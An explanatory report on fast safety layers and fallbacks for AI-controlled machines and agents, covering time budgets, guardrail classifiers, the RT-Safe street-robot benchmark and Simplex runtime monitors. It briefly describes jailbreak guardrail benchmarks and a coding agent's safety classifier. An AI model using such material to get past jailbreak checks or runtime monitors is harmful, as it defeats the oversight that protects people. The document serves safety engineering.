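# Compact safety models and cached rule sets for bounded emergency decisions by AI systems

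## What an emergency fallback must do before the deadline

An emergency fallback is a restricted action, or a simple controller, that takes over when an automated system can no longer rely on its normal operation. Aircraft, cars, robots and software agents all have such fallbacks. A safety check is useful only if it finishes while some action can still prevent the harm, but more thorough checks usually take longer. This conflict between speed and thoroughness has become more common because engineers now use large AI models to steer machines and run commands, and one decision can take several seconds. Designers therefore place a faster, narrower safety layer beside the large model and let that layer act alone when time is short.

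The eight cases in the following sections range from collision avoidance in aircraft to the check a coding agent applies before running a command. They were chosen because each has a published design or measurements. They are not a random sample, and systems whose makers publish nothing may fail in other ways or at other rates.

### The time budget

The deadline is the last moment at which an action can still prevent the harm. The time budget is what remains until then: the time to the hazard minus the time needed to act. Take a car that travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) toward an obstacle 40 m ahead, with brakes that slow it by 6 m/s². A car with speed v and deceleration a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, here 225/12 or 18.75 m. It can drive the other 21.25 m at full speed, which takes about 1.4 s. The same result in terms of time, with d for the distance to the obstacle, is

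time budget = d/v − v/2a = 2.67 s − 1.25 s ≈ 1.4 s.

The 1.25 s is the time the car would have needed to cover those 18.75 m at its original speed. The braking itself lasts 2.5 s.

Capturing the image, computing an answer, sending the command and building up pressure in the brakes must all fit into the 1.4 s. Latency, the time from receiving an observation to having a usable answer, is only part of that. A late answer still has some value, because braking that begins after 2 s reduces the speed of impact from 15 m/s to about 10. Large models are much too slow. In *RT-Safe*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026) let eight vision-language models, which take images as well as text, steer a simulated street robot, and the models needed between 4.9 and 40.4 s per decision on average. Even with the 4.9 s delay, the car in the example would hit the obstacle more than two seconds before the answer arrived.

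*Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) collects formal definitions of such deadlines from traffic research. Time To Brake is the latest moment at which braking can still avoid the collision. Time To React is the latest moment at which any manoeuvre from a fixed set, such as braking, steering or accelerating hard, can still avoid it. The deadline therefore depends on which manoeuvres are available. A car that may also steer can sometimes wait longer than one that may only brake, but its fast layer then has more options to choose between.

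*Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) turns the budget into a scheduling rule with a proof. The controller tracks how long its current course is guaranteed to stay safe and checks this time at fixed intervals. For example, if it checks every 0.1 s and a new computation takes at most 0.5 s, the computation can start when more than 0.6 s remains and will finish with at least one interval to spare. When between 0.1 and 0.6 s remains, the course stays safe until the next check, whether or not the computation has finished. When 0.1 s or less remains, the fallback starts immediately.

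The proof needs an upper limit on computing time, and neural networks often lack a dependable one. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* that the usual software and hardware for running these networks optimise the average case, so individual delays vary widely. A delay that was tolerable in testing may also stop being tolerable when conditions change. *When Delay Meets Drift* (2026) found, across 4,000 paired robot episodes, that a delay did almost no harm when the camera viewpoint matched the training data but became a major source of unsafe behaviour when the viewpoint shifted.

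### Three kinds of fast layer

A compact safety model is a small classifier or network that gives a safety verdict fast enough to act on. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes one that checks every user request to an AI agent and every response from the agent. It outputs a single token for allow or block, so almost all of its time is spent processing the input. Every input starts with the same instructions and policy text, so the server processes that part once and reuses the result. In tests at 5 to 50 requests per second, 90% of calls finished within about 61 ms, against a target of 100 ms.

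To build a cached rule set, engineers write rules, compute a table or store judgments before deployment, and the running system only looks them up. A lookup can take almost no time, but not every system that uses rules is that fast. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) measured six safety checks on a simulated household robot. The purely rule-based AgentSpec added 0.00 s per task. RoboGuard and RoboSafe also enforce rules, but they call a language model to interpret or apply them, and added 7.59 s and 22.81 s respectively.

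A simple backup controller produces an action instead of a verdict. In the Simplex design that Nesti and colleagues use, a monitor switches from a learned controller to a simpler one when the machine's state becomes dangerous. A related method keeps the main model in control but adjusts its movements to avoid obstacles. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) reports a filter of this kind for robots. The filter takes 49.3 ms of a 50 ms control step, while the main model takes 243 ms to produce a batch of eight actions. The 49.3 ms is a mean over 200 steps, so a step more than 0.7 ms slower than average would miss the deadline.

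Components this small can handle an emergency because the decision is bounded in three ways. First, the system chooses from a short list of permitted actions. Second, its response has a defined end. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023), an alarm starts a precomputed control sequence, which runs until the machine reaches a set of states in which a recovery controller can keep it safe. Third, someone or something else takes over responsibility at a set point. Without this handover, a car that has braked correctly would stay stopped in the road. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, goes back to asking the user for approval after its safety classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in total.

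### Error rates and cascades

A fast check's false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags or blocks, and its false-negative rate, or miss rate, is the share of dangerous cases it lets through. *An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 2.7% and a miss rate of 2.0% for a classifier that screens language models in road-traffic systems. The full set of checks around that classifier takes at most 118 ms in 95% of cases, compared with roughly 4 s for the large models behind it, which run centrally rather than at the roadside.

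Because emergencies are rare, most alarms would be false even at these rates. If one case in a thousand is dangerous, then out of 100,000 cases the classifier would catch 98 of the 100 dangerous ones and raise about 2,700 false alarms, so only one alarm in 29 would be real. Checking the same run repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely. *DreamGuard* (2026), a safety check for software agents, counts a harmless run as a false positive if the check intervenes at any step. If errors are independent, a check that wrongly flags 1% of steps would interrupt about 40% of harmless fifty-step runs.

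Designers can usually buy a lower miss rate with more false positives. Three of the checks that Wang and colleagues measured show how steep the price can be:

| Check | Method | Added time per task | Dangerous instructions missed | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | fixed rules, matched against text and state | 0.00 s | 80.5% | 3.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, reading the text instruction only | one call to a fine-tuned classifier | under 1 s | 40.0% | 2.7% |
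| RoboSafe | language model applies rules before every action | 22.81 s | 7.2% | 91.0% |

RoboSafe misses the fewest dangerous instructions but makes the robot nearly useless. More computing time did not reliably improve detection. RoboGuard took 7.59 s and failed to intervene on 82% of the dangerous instructions, although it still halved the share that ended in harm, from 48% to 24%, by sending faulty plans back for revision. All the dangerous instructions were jailbreaks, wordings that an attacker crafts to get around a model's safety training, so miss rates for ordinary accidents could be quite different.

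A cascade is meant to provide the accuracy of a slow check at close to the speed of a fast one. A fast check runs on every case and passes only the flagged cases to a reviewer, either a larger model or a human, for a more thorough examination. If the fast check takes 50 ms, the reviewer takes 4 s, and 1% of cases go to the reviewer, the average time is 90 ms. That average is misleading for emergencies, because the flagged cases are the ones with a deadline, and each waits 4.05 s for both checks. The car in the example would need a fallback that acts while the reviewer is still working. A cascade also cannot catch a dangerous case that the fast check fails to flag, since the reviewer never receives it.

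### When no answer arrives in time

If the check has returned nothing by the deadline, the system stops, blocks the action or carries on, depending on its default. Each option has consequences, so whoever sets the default makes a safety decision in advance for every case in which the check is late.

*The Alignment Flywheel* (2026) proposes a default that varies with the risk. If the safety check exceeds its time limit, the system blocks a high-risk action and opens a case for audit. It may let a lower-risk action proceed, but must log and escalate it. Repeated timeouts put the whole deployment into a reduced mode. This approach is sensible when blocking an action leaves things unchanged, such as when a program tries to delete a file. It offers less guidance for a machine that is already moving among people.

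Stopping is a safe default for the robot in *AGM* (2026), whose progress checks run on a separate machine over a network link that can fail. When a query fails, the robot holds still and tries again after a pause, and the software never makes up a verdict. An additional timeout breaks any deadlock. Stopping only delays the task, as long as the robot was not in the middle of something dangerous.

Stopping was not a safe fallback for the robotaxis of Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving subsidiary, during a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025. That evening the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire truck on the way to an active fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Standing still kept the car from hitting anything but endangered people several streets away. *Waymo pauses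 service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) describes a similar but milder problem in November 2026, when cars that could not navigate flooded streets caused traffic jams.

"Stop" can mean several different actions. A 2022 essay from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society proposes a hierarchy of stopping places that includes an active traffic lane, a narrow shoulder, a wide shoulder and a parking lot. A fallback that can only halt on the spot is limited to the worst of these.

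### Four ways in which coverage fails

A coverage gap is a situation that the fast layer does not represent, does not recognise, or responds to incorrectly. These gaps arise at different points between the event and the response, and a repair at one point does not close gaps at the others.

The rules may not cover the situation at all. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues, 2026) discusses SACRED, a set of distance rules whose designers worked through the positions and speeds that two vehicles can have on a motorway. The rules did not cover four-way intersections. More computing power at run time would not have filled that gap, and other researchers later had to write additional rules.

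In other cases the situation is represented, but the trigger, the condition that activates the fallback, fails to detect the danger. A common trigger is time to collision, which projects current distance and speed forward. It suits cars better than pedestrians, who can turn abruptly. Gamerdinger and colleagues found that when this trigger flagged a pedestrian as critical it was right 99% of the time, but it flagged only 3% of the pedestrians who were critical. Their own rule for pedestrians raised that share to 45%. Both shares come from simulated traffic labelled by other rules, so they measure how well each trigger matches a chosen standard of caution, not how many collisions it missed. The gap is still far too large for labelling to explain. When a trigger fails to fire, anything proved about the fallback also stops applying. The guarantee in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with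 Fallback-Safe MPC*, for example, holds only as long as the monitor does not miss a fault.

A fallback can also trigger correctly but prescribe the wrong action. *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (Gautham et al., 2022) gives the example of braking that would normally avoid a collision but comes too late on snow. In the worked example, a surface that halves the deceleration to 3 m/s² doubles the stopping distance to 37.5 m and cuts the time budget from 1.4 s to less than 0.2 s. A rule computed for dry asphalt would start braking more than a second too late. Braking harder is not a general remedy, because full braking may itself cause a rear-end collision or a loss of traction (Beyerer, Doll and colleagues, *General Fail-Safe Emergency Stopping for Highly Automated Vehicles*).

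Finally, the fast layer may correctly pass a case on when the path to the larger reviewer is overloaded. Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a human. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals during the December power cut. The company said a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests led to delays that added to the congestion. An arrangement that works when one car needs confirmation can fail in a citywide emergency, because hundreds of cars need it at once.

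## Large models steering a street robot in real time: the RT-Safe benchmark

In RT-Safe, a benchmark that Xu and colleagues published in October 2026, a large vision-language model steers a simulated delivery robot in real time, with no faster safety layer beside it. The robot follows 36 routes on five maps and must keep to pavements and marked crossings, obey traffic lights and avoid pedestrians, moving objects and vehicles. The eight models tested were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6, Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling, and an experimental version of DeepSeek V4 Flash that accepts images.

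### How a run works

At each step the model receives the current camera image, frames from the robot's previous action, and text giving the direction and distance of the next waypoint and the outcome of recent actions. It replies with one of 16 actions: seven moves of 1, 2 or 4 m, six turns, and three waits of 1, 2 or 3 s. The robot travels at 2 m/s, so the longest move takes 2 s. After each action, the robot stands still until the model's next reply is complete, whereas a drone has to stay in the air while it waits.

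To isolate the effect of delay, the researchers ran every model on every route twice from the same starting scene, once in static mode, where the simulator pauses while the model produces its reply, and once in real-time mode, where pedestrians and traffic keep moving. The comparison covers 288 pairs of runs in the hard setting, in which all the scripted pedestrians, objects and hazards are active.

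A collision is passive if it happens during inference, and active if it happens while the robot carries out an action or recovers from an earlier collision. Passive collisions therefore cannot occur in static mode. In one recorded step from a real-time run, a pedestrian blocked the robot's path and the model sensibly chose to wait 1 s for the person to pass, but it took 5.83 s to decide. A pedestrian had already collided with the robot while the model was making its previous decision.

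### What changed when the world kept moving

| Hard setting, all eight models | World frozen during inference | World moving during inference |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the destination | 91.3% | 94.1% |
| Runs that reached it without a safety event | 19.8% | 0.7% |
| Collisions per run | 3.31 | 40.68 |
| of which active | 3.31 | 6.38 |
| of which passive | 0 | 34.31 |
| Runs ended by a vehicle collision | 25 of 288 | 17 of 288 |
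| Decisions per run | 46.4 | 59.7 |
| Seconds per decision | 17.3 | 18.9 |

A safety event is any collision, any traffic violation, or contact with a hazard such as a patch of oil. Only 2 of the 288 runs finished without a safety event when the world was moving, compared with 57 when it was frozen. Collisions rose about twelvefold in real time, and about 84% of those real-time collisions were passive.

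An average decision took 18.9 s and most actions took 1 or 2 s, so the robot spent roughly nine-tenths of its time waiting for the model. The 84% therefore does not mean that deciding is more dangerous per second than moving. Active collisions also nearly doubled. More decisions per run explain part of the increase, but active collisions per decision still rose by about half. A likely reason is that the model's information was out of date by the time the robot moved. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s covers about 26 m in 18.9 s, so the robot may move into a very different scene from the one the model assessed.

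Vehicle collisions, the most severe accidents, fell from 25 to 17 in real-time mode, a drop small enough to be chance. In both modes, every run that failed to reach its destination ended in a vehicle collision, so the completion rate is the share of runs without one. All 17 real-time collisions involved cars that the simulator sends toward the robot after it has broken a traffic rule, for example by entering a crossing on red. Avoiding them depended largely on obeying the rules, which does not require a fast answer.

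Faster answers alone would not make these models safe. Four in five runs still contained a safety event when the world was frozen while the model worked out its reply, which is equivalent to an instant reply. Some of these events involved visible, stationary hazards.

### Waiting time as an explanation

Multiplying a model's average latency by its average number of decisions gives the approximate time the robot spends waiting per run. Claude Sonnet 5 took 4.9 s per decision and made about 55 decisions, for a total wait of four and a half minutes, and had 19.6 collisions per run averaged over the three difficulty levels. Grok 4.6 took 40.4 s per decision and made about 61 decisions, for a total of 41 minutes, and had 59.5 collisions. A slow model can compensate by moving further with each decision. Inkling took 26 s per decision but chose many 4 m moves, so it needed only 38.5 decisions, and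 it had 21.9 collisions.

Across the eight models, a straight line based on total waiting time accounts for 93% of the variation in collisions. Xu and colleagues found that latency alone accounts for 78%. But eight points are very few, and two of them largely determine the result. Grok and DeepSeek spent more than 2,000 s per run waiting, while none of the others spent much more than 1,000 s. Without these two, a line refitted to the published averages accounts for about 22% of the variation. The data therefore support the claim that two very slow models had far more collisions, but they explain little about the differences among the other six.

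Some correlation is also built into the measure, because a longer wait leaves more time in which a passive collision can occur. The models differ in much more than speed, and their latencies include delays from the services that host them. The averages are also unstable for some models. When the researchers repeated eight routes with three random seeds, DeepSeek averaged 55 collisions with a standard deviation of 19.

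*When Delay Meets Drift* found that the harm from a delay also depends on the camera view. The study simulated a robot arm and counted a violation when the arm knocked an uninvolved object more than 2 cm or pressed on something with more than 150 N. With the familiar camera view, a delay of 0.4 s raised the share of episodes with a violation from 4.5% to 8.0%. With the camera turned by 60°, the same delay raised it from 21.5% to 58.5%. If the two effects were additive, the combined rate would be 21.5 + 8.0 − 4.5 = 25%, so the interaction added 33.5 percentage points.

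### More reasoning time

Changing how long the same model reasons gives better evidence about the effect of delay than comparing different models. Most providers let users set a reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it replies. Xu and colleagues ran all eight models on the hard routes at their default effort and at the highest setting they tested. At the higher setting, average active collisions per run fell from 6.4 to 5.9, but passive collisions rose from 34.3 to 56.1. Completion rose only from 94.1% to 94.8%, and all 288 high-effort runs had at least one safety event.

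Active collisions fell slightly on average, but the change varied widely between models, with decreases for five and increases for three. Passive collisions rose for seven of the eight models and stayed about the same for GPT-5.6 Sol. Each cell in the following table gives the seconds per decision, then active and passive collisions per run.

| Model | Lowest effort | Default | Highest effort |
|---|---|---|---|
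| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5 s; 24.3 and 13.9 | 5.2 s; 8.9 and 12.0 | 24.2 s; 1.8 and 44.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.8 s; 6.0 and 19.3 | 5.8 s; 5.4 and 13.6 | 51.9 s; 4.2 and 60.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5.4 s; 2.7 and 16.0 | 12.6 s; 5.5 and 27.5 | 36.7 s; 8.2 and 73.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.4 s; 3.3 and 16.6 | 7.7 s; 8.0 and 21.8 | 14.6 s; 17.0 and 34.8 |

Sonnet had fewer active collisions at each higher level of reasoning effort, which fits the usual expectation that more thought leads to better actions. But the extra waiting did far more harm than the better actions prevented. For Gemini and Astra, more reasoning increased both active collisions and the harm from waiting.

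Less reasoning was not reliably safer either. At its lowest effort, Sonnet had nearly three times as many active collisions as at its default. Fable answered in half the time but needed twice as many decisions, many of them turns and waits, and three of its runs reached the decision limit. Designers therefore cannot get a dependable fast layer just by reducing a large model's reasoning. Even the quickest setting, at 2.8 s, would be too slow for the braking car in the previous section, whose time budget was 1.4 s.

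### How much harm the collisions represent

The two modes differed in their instructions as well as their timing. The real-time prompt included a warning that longer reasoning and longer moves increase exposure to moving obstacles, and an instruction to prefer safer actions in busy surroundings. The static prompt stated that the world was paused. In real-time mode, the models responded with shorter moves, and the share of 4 m moves fell from about 33% to 15%. Shorter moves require more decisions and therefore more waiting, but this can explain only a small part of the gap between the modes. If passive collisions are proportional to the number of decisions, real-time runs limited to the 46.4 decisions of the static runs would still have had about 27 passive collisions each instead of 34. The effect of the wording on active collisions is harder to estimate, because the advice could have prevented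 some and the extra decisions could have caused others.

A more serious problem is that the robot was standing still during the passive collisions. The benchmark reads the simulator's contact counter before and after each decision but does not check whether several counts come from the same person. So one pedestrian who keeps pressing against the robot can add many collisions, and 34 collisions could involve far fewer than 34 people. The safe-completion rate avoids this problem because a single contact disqualifies a run.

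Neither measure shows whether a real pedestrian would have walked into the robot. *SimWorld* (Ren, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark's simulator in detail. In its published simulation loop, pedestrians perceive vehicles and traffic signals, but robots are not listed. The paper mentions pedestrians avoiding obstacles locally only at intersections. *SimWorld-Robotics* (2025), which covers a related version for robots, adds that pedestrians follow fixed rules that users can override, so the pedestrians in RT-Safe may behave differently. If they do not step around a stationary robot, many of the passive collisions are people bumping into an obstacle that most real pedestrians would avoid. A robot that stops for 20 s on a narrow pavement or in the middle of a crossing would still be a hazard, but 34 collisions per run is not a credible estimate for a real street.

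### A small policy trained for the task

Xu and colleagues also trained a much smaller model to steer the robot. They started with Qwen3.5-4B, which has about four billion parameters, and added an output layer that estimates the future reward of each of the 16 actions. The robot takes the action with the highest estimate. The reward is one point for each metre of progress, minus ten points for an active collision, five for a passive one and 0.1 for each second.

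The researchers used offline reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from recorded runs. A hand-written planner with access to the pedestrians' exact speeds produced the first 105 training runs. The researchers trained a policy on these, used it to steer another 120 runs, and then trained a new policy on both sets. Unlike the planner, the policy receives only the kind of input that the large models receive.

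The test used 16 tasks on two maps that were not in the training data, with two random seeds for each task:

| Method, all based on Qwen3.5-4B | Runs completed | Collisions per run | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, without training | 8 of 32 | 9.16 | 17.8 |
| Trained to imitate the planner | 28 of 32 | 5.28 | 6.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on both sets of runs | 28 of 32 | 1.59 | 2.0 |

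The improvement came from the trained policy making better use of each decision. It advanced 2.94 m per step, compared with 0.62 m for the prompted model. Speed was not a factor, because all three methods had a fixed delay of 3 s per decision, roughly the time the prompted model needs. The trained policy might run faster than that, since it computes its choice in one pass and writes no text, but the researchers did not test it at its own speed.

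The result shows that training can make a small model considerably safer under a fixed delay, at least in this simulator. It cannot be compared directly with the large models' 40.68 collisions, because the test used the easy setting, which has fewer pedestrians and hazards. Training and testing also used the same simulator, so the policy may have learned habits that suit only the simulator's scripted pedestrians. All four of the policy's failed runs ended in vehicle collisions, the same number as for imitation. The study does not report a safe-completion rate for the policy.

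### No fast fallback took part

None of these experiments included a separate fast layer that could stop or correct an action. The test software handles replies it cannot parse and puts the robot back after it hits a building, but neither function detects danger ahead. The trained policy replaces the large model instead of supervising it. RT-Safe therefore shows a need for a fast layer but does not measure its benefit.

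It also suggests that the simplest fallback, halting the robot when someone comes close, would achieve little here. Halting could prevent some of the 6.38 active collisions per run, but none of the 34.31 passive ones, because the robot had already halted when they happened. To prevent passive collisions, a fast layer would have to move the robot out of the way or choose a better place to wait, which requires more permitted actions and a reliable view of the surroundings.

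*Slow Brain, Fast Planner* (Peng, He and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for such an arrangement from tests of a four-wheeled delivery robot on five sidewalk routes. The robot combines a fast planner with a vision-language model. The planner runs on a laptop and proposes new paths five times per second. The large model runs in the cloud and picks one of the proposed paths, but its answer typically takes 1.5 to 3 s to arrive. By then the chosen path is out of date, so the system gives extra weight to the current paths that most resemble it. This weight shrinks with the age of the answer by a factor of e^(−age/τ), where τ is typically 3 to 5 s. With τ = 4 s, a 3-second-old answer has about 47% of its original weight.

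A human operator took over whenever the robot was about to leave the sidewalk, hit something or otherwise become unsafe. This happened 8.15 times per 100 m when the robot followed the large model's latest choice until the next one arrived, 3.49 times with the planner alone, and 0.87 times with the best combination of the two. The planner alone was safer than the delayed large model alone, but it still benefited from the model's advice. However, Peng and colleagues tested a planner that steers continuously, not a fallback that takes over in an emergency. The large model could also choose only among the paths that the planner proposed, so it could not help when none of them was good.

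## A simple backup controller behind a learned one: the Simplex design

In the Simplex design, a simple controller takes over before a complex one can bring the machine into a state from which it cannot recover. The models in RT-Safe lacked this protective layer. Simplex belongs to runtime assurance, a family of designs in which a trusted component checks an untrusted one during operation and overrides it when necessary.

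### Three parts, and where they came from

The high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, does the normal work. The safe controller is the fallback. It may be slow or clumsy, but it is simple enough for engineers to prove what it can do. The monitor reads the machine's state many times per second and switches control of the motors between the two controllers. Engineers have to verify only the safe controller and the monitor, so a larger neural network does not make verification harder.

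The computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues first developed the design to upgrade control software without shutting down a plant. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe a line manager who blocked a proven process improvement because the last change to the control code had halted production. The usual protection, having several computers vote, did not help with upgrades. The old versions outvoted a new one installed on a minority of the computers, and a bug in a new version installed on the majority brought down the system. Sha and colleagues therefore let two redundant controllers issue different commands, provided that both met the same safety requirements.

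Sha set out the switching design in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation supervised by Sha, describes the design as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the design with the simple example of sorting a list. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot verify a fast one. A small verified wrapper lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any. The wrapper then checks in a single pass that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final output is always correct.

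A steering command is harder to check, because often nobody can tell from the command alone whether it is correct. Sha proposes checking the state it leads to instead. The system executes a doubtful command if the safe controller could still handle the resulting state, and rejects it otherwise.

### The recoverable set

The recoverable set contains every state from which the safe controller could take over and keep the machine within its safety limits until it settles. Control engineers often start from a larger set, the region of attraction, which contains every state from which a controller eventually stabilises the machine. Being in this region is not sufficient for safety, because the machine may break a limit before it stabilises, as when a robot hits a wall while returning to its path.

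For a car that must stop before an obstacle, the state is the distance d to the obstacle and the speed v. If the safe controller decelerates the car at a rate b, the car is recoverable as long as d is at least v²/(2b). At a speed of 10 m/s and a deceleration of 5 m/s², the car needs 10 m to stop. If the monitor waits until 9 m to switch, the safe controller can no longer prevent the collision.

Switching at exactly 10 m would work only if the monitor checked continuously, because the learned controller can take the car out of the recoverable set between checks. At each check, the monitor must therefore establish that the car will still be recoverable at the next one, whatever the learned controller does in between.

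### What a slow monitor costs

Suppose that the monitor checks every T seconds and the learned controller might accelerate at a until the next check. The safe controller must take over when the distance falls below

d = vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/2b.

The first two terms are the distance the car may cover before the next check, and the last is the braking distance from the speed it may have reached by then. With v = 10 m/s, a = 3 m/s² and b = 5 m/s², the results are:

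| Time between checks | Distance covered before the next check | Speed reached | Braking distance | Switch at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1.0 m | 10.3 m/s | 10.6 m | 11.6 m |
| 0.5 s | 5.4 m | 11.5 m/s | 13.2 m | 18.6 m |
| 2 s | 26.0 m | 16.0 m/s | 25.6 m | 51.6 m |
| 4.9 s | 85.0 m | 24.7 m/s | 61.0 m | 146.0 m |

If the car is further away than the distance in the last column, even the worst behaviour leaves it recoverable at the next check. If it is closer, the safe controller takes over at once and can still stop the car, because the previous check ensured that it could. The same reasoning applies at every check, provided that the car starts in a recoverable state.

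A slow monitor that follows this rule always switches in time, but it makes the car much less useful. The car that switches at 51.6 m needs only 10 m to brake and stops more than 40 m short of the obstacle. With 20 m of clear road ahead, the rule allows a speed of 13.4 m/s if checks come every 0.1 s, but only 3.0 m/s if they come every 2 s. The last row uses the shortest average latency among the models in RT-Safe at their default settings. At that latency, the learned controller could not start at all with 20 m of clear road, because the rule requires almost 58 m even from a standstill.

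Part of the switching distance comes from the assumption that the learned controller will accelerate. If the hardware prevented acceleration, the switching distance for a 2 s interval would fall from 51.6 to 30 m. A monitor can also predict the effect of the action the learned controller has proposed, instead of the worst action it could take. The prediction then has to be accurate, and experiments on real machines show that this is difficult.

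### From the pendulum to the pavement

Nesti and colleagues tested the design on a rotary pendulum, which falls over unless a controller keeps balancing it. A small neural network balanced it, with a standard linear controller as the fallback. The researchers approximated the recoverable set with an ellipsoid and expressed the pendulum's position within it as a single number, 0 at equilibrium and 1 at the edge. The monitor switched to the fallback at 1 and returned control to the network only below 0.1, which stopped the two controllers from alternating rapidly. Computing this number took less than 0.4 microseconds. The network took up to 3.98 ms to produce an output, just inside the 4 ms control period, and the monitor also switched to the fallback if the output was missing.

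This monitor checked the pendulum's current state, not a predicted one. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that one bad command could therefore push the pendulum out of the recoverable states before the monitor reacted. They accepted this gap in the safety argument because their ellipsoid was much smaller than the true set of recoverable states and the problem never occurred in their tests.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, added a margin to a delivery robot's switching threshold to account for its movement between checks. The robot had to stay within 1 m of its planned path. To find the recoverable set, the researchers simulated the fallback, a simple path follower limited to 0.5 m/s, from 11,907 starting states on 100 random paths each. In the region they accepted, the robot never strayed more than 0.681 m from the path.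 At 1 m/s it can move 0.05 m between checks, so they lowered the threshold to 0.631 m.

They then cut short the training of a learned controller so that it would behave unsafely. On its own, it strayed up to 2.75 m from a square test track in 30 simulated runs. With the monitor and the fallback, the maximum was 0.94 m. This met the 1 m requirement but exceeded the 0.681 m limit suggested by the earlier simulations. The track had sharper turns than the random paths, so the precomputed set did not cover every situation that arose, and the system met the requirement only because the requirement allowed some distance beyond 0.681 m.

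### Fault injection on a real robot

A second study, *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026), used proof instead of sampling. Software divided the possible positions and headings into cells and calculated bounds on every path the robot could take from each cell under the fallback's control. It accepted a cell only if all those paths stayed within 1 m and led back to the planned route. The calculation took about 100 minutes per fallback on a laptop. At run time the monitor only looks up cells in this cached rule set. Over 81,749 checks, the lookup took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, within the 50 ms control period.

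To inject faults, the researchers used a conventional path follower as the high-performance controller and reversed its steering. In 4,000 simulated runs in which the robot moved exactly as the equations predicted, it never left the 1 m margin, although the monitor checked only one control period ahead. Checking one period ahead was no longer enough in a more realistic simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise, or on the real robot. The following table covers circular tracks. The real-robot figures combine three fallback arrangements and three curvatures.

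| How far the monitor looked ahead | Largest deviation, realistic simulation | Largest deviation, real robot | Fallback activations, real robot | Safety violations, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 3.28 m | 11.44 m | 48 | 27 |
| 0.25 s | 1.22 m | 2.31 m | 58 | 36 |
| 0.5 s | 0.81 m | 1.11 m | 129 | 3 |
| 0.75 s | 0.47 m | 0.68 m | 70 | 0 |

The proof was sound, but it assumed a robot that does not slip and responds instantly. When the real robot overshot, it left the cells for which the proof held, and the fallback was no longer guaranteed to bring it back. Looking further ahead makes the monitor switch earlier, which leaves room for such errors. But the researchers found the necessary 0.75 s look-ahead by trial, so the real robot's safety rests on tests as well as the proof. There were no violations in 70 activations, but the true violation rate could still be as high as about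 4%.

The final test used a neural network trained to imitate a human operator on an urban route, without injected faults. In three runs the robot stayed within 0.41 m of its path, and the fallback took over about once per run for roughly a second, not counting activations at the start and finish. The monitor used a look-ahead time of 0.6 s. Earlier tests had produced violations at 0.5 s but not at 0.75 s. Three runs of a well-behaved network provide little evidence about rare failures.

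### Synergistic Simplex: protecting perception

A monitor that uses the distance to an obstacle cannot help if the system never detects the obstacle. Perception Simplex, an earlier design by Sha and others, therefore places a second obstacle detector beside the neural network. This detector applies classical geometry to lidar scans, which measure distances with laser light. It provably detects any obstacle at distance x whose height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. This minimum height rises with distance, which limits how fast the car can travel and still stop for any obstacle the detector is guaranteed to find. If the network misses a dangerous obstacle, the safety layer brings the car to a full stop.

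The detector cannot locate lanes, so the car also stops for obstacles beside its lane. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan, Sha and colleagues, 2026) lets the safety layer use the network's lane detection. The safety layer still brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, but it only releases the throttle for those in an adjacent lane and ignores those farther to the side.

They tested this in a driving simulator with stationary obstacles, clear weather and no other traffic. To imitate a missed detection, they recorded the network's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. Each design had ten runs per scenario:

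| Design | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the adjacent lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex, with lane information | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The car did not hit the obstacle in the adjacent lane under any design. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, neither protected car completed the route, because a run ended as soon as the car stopped.

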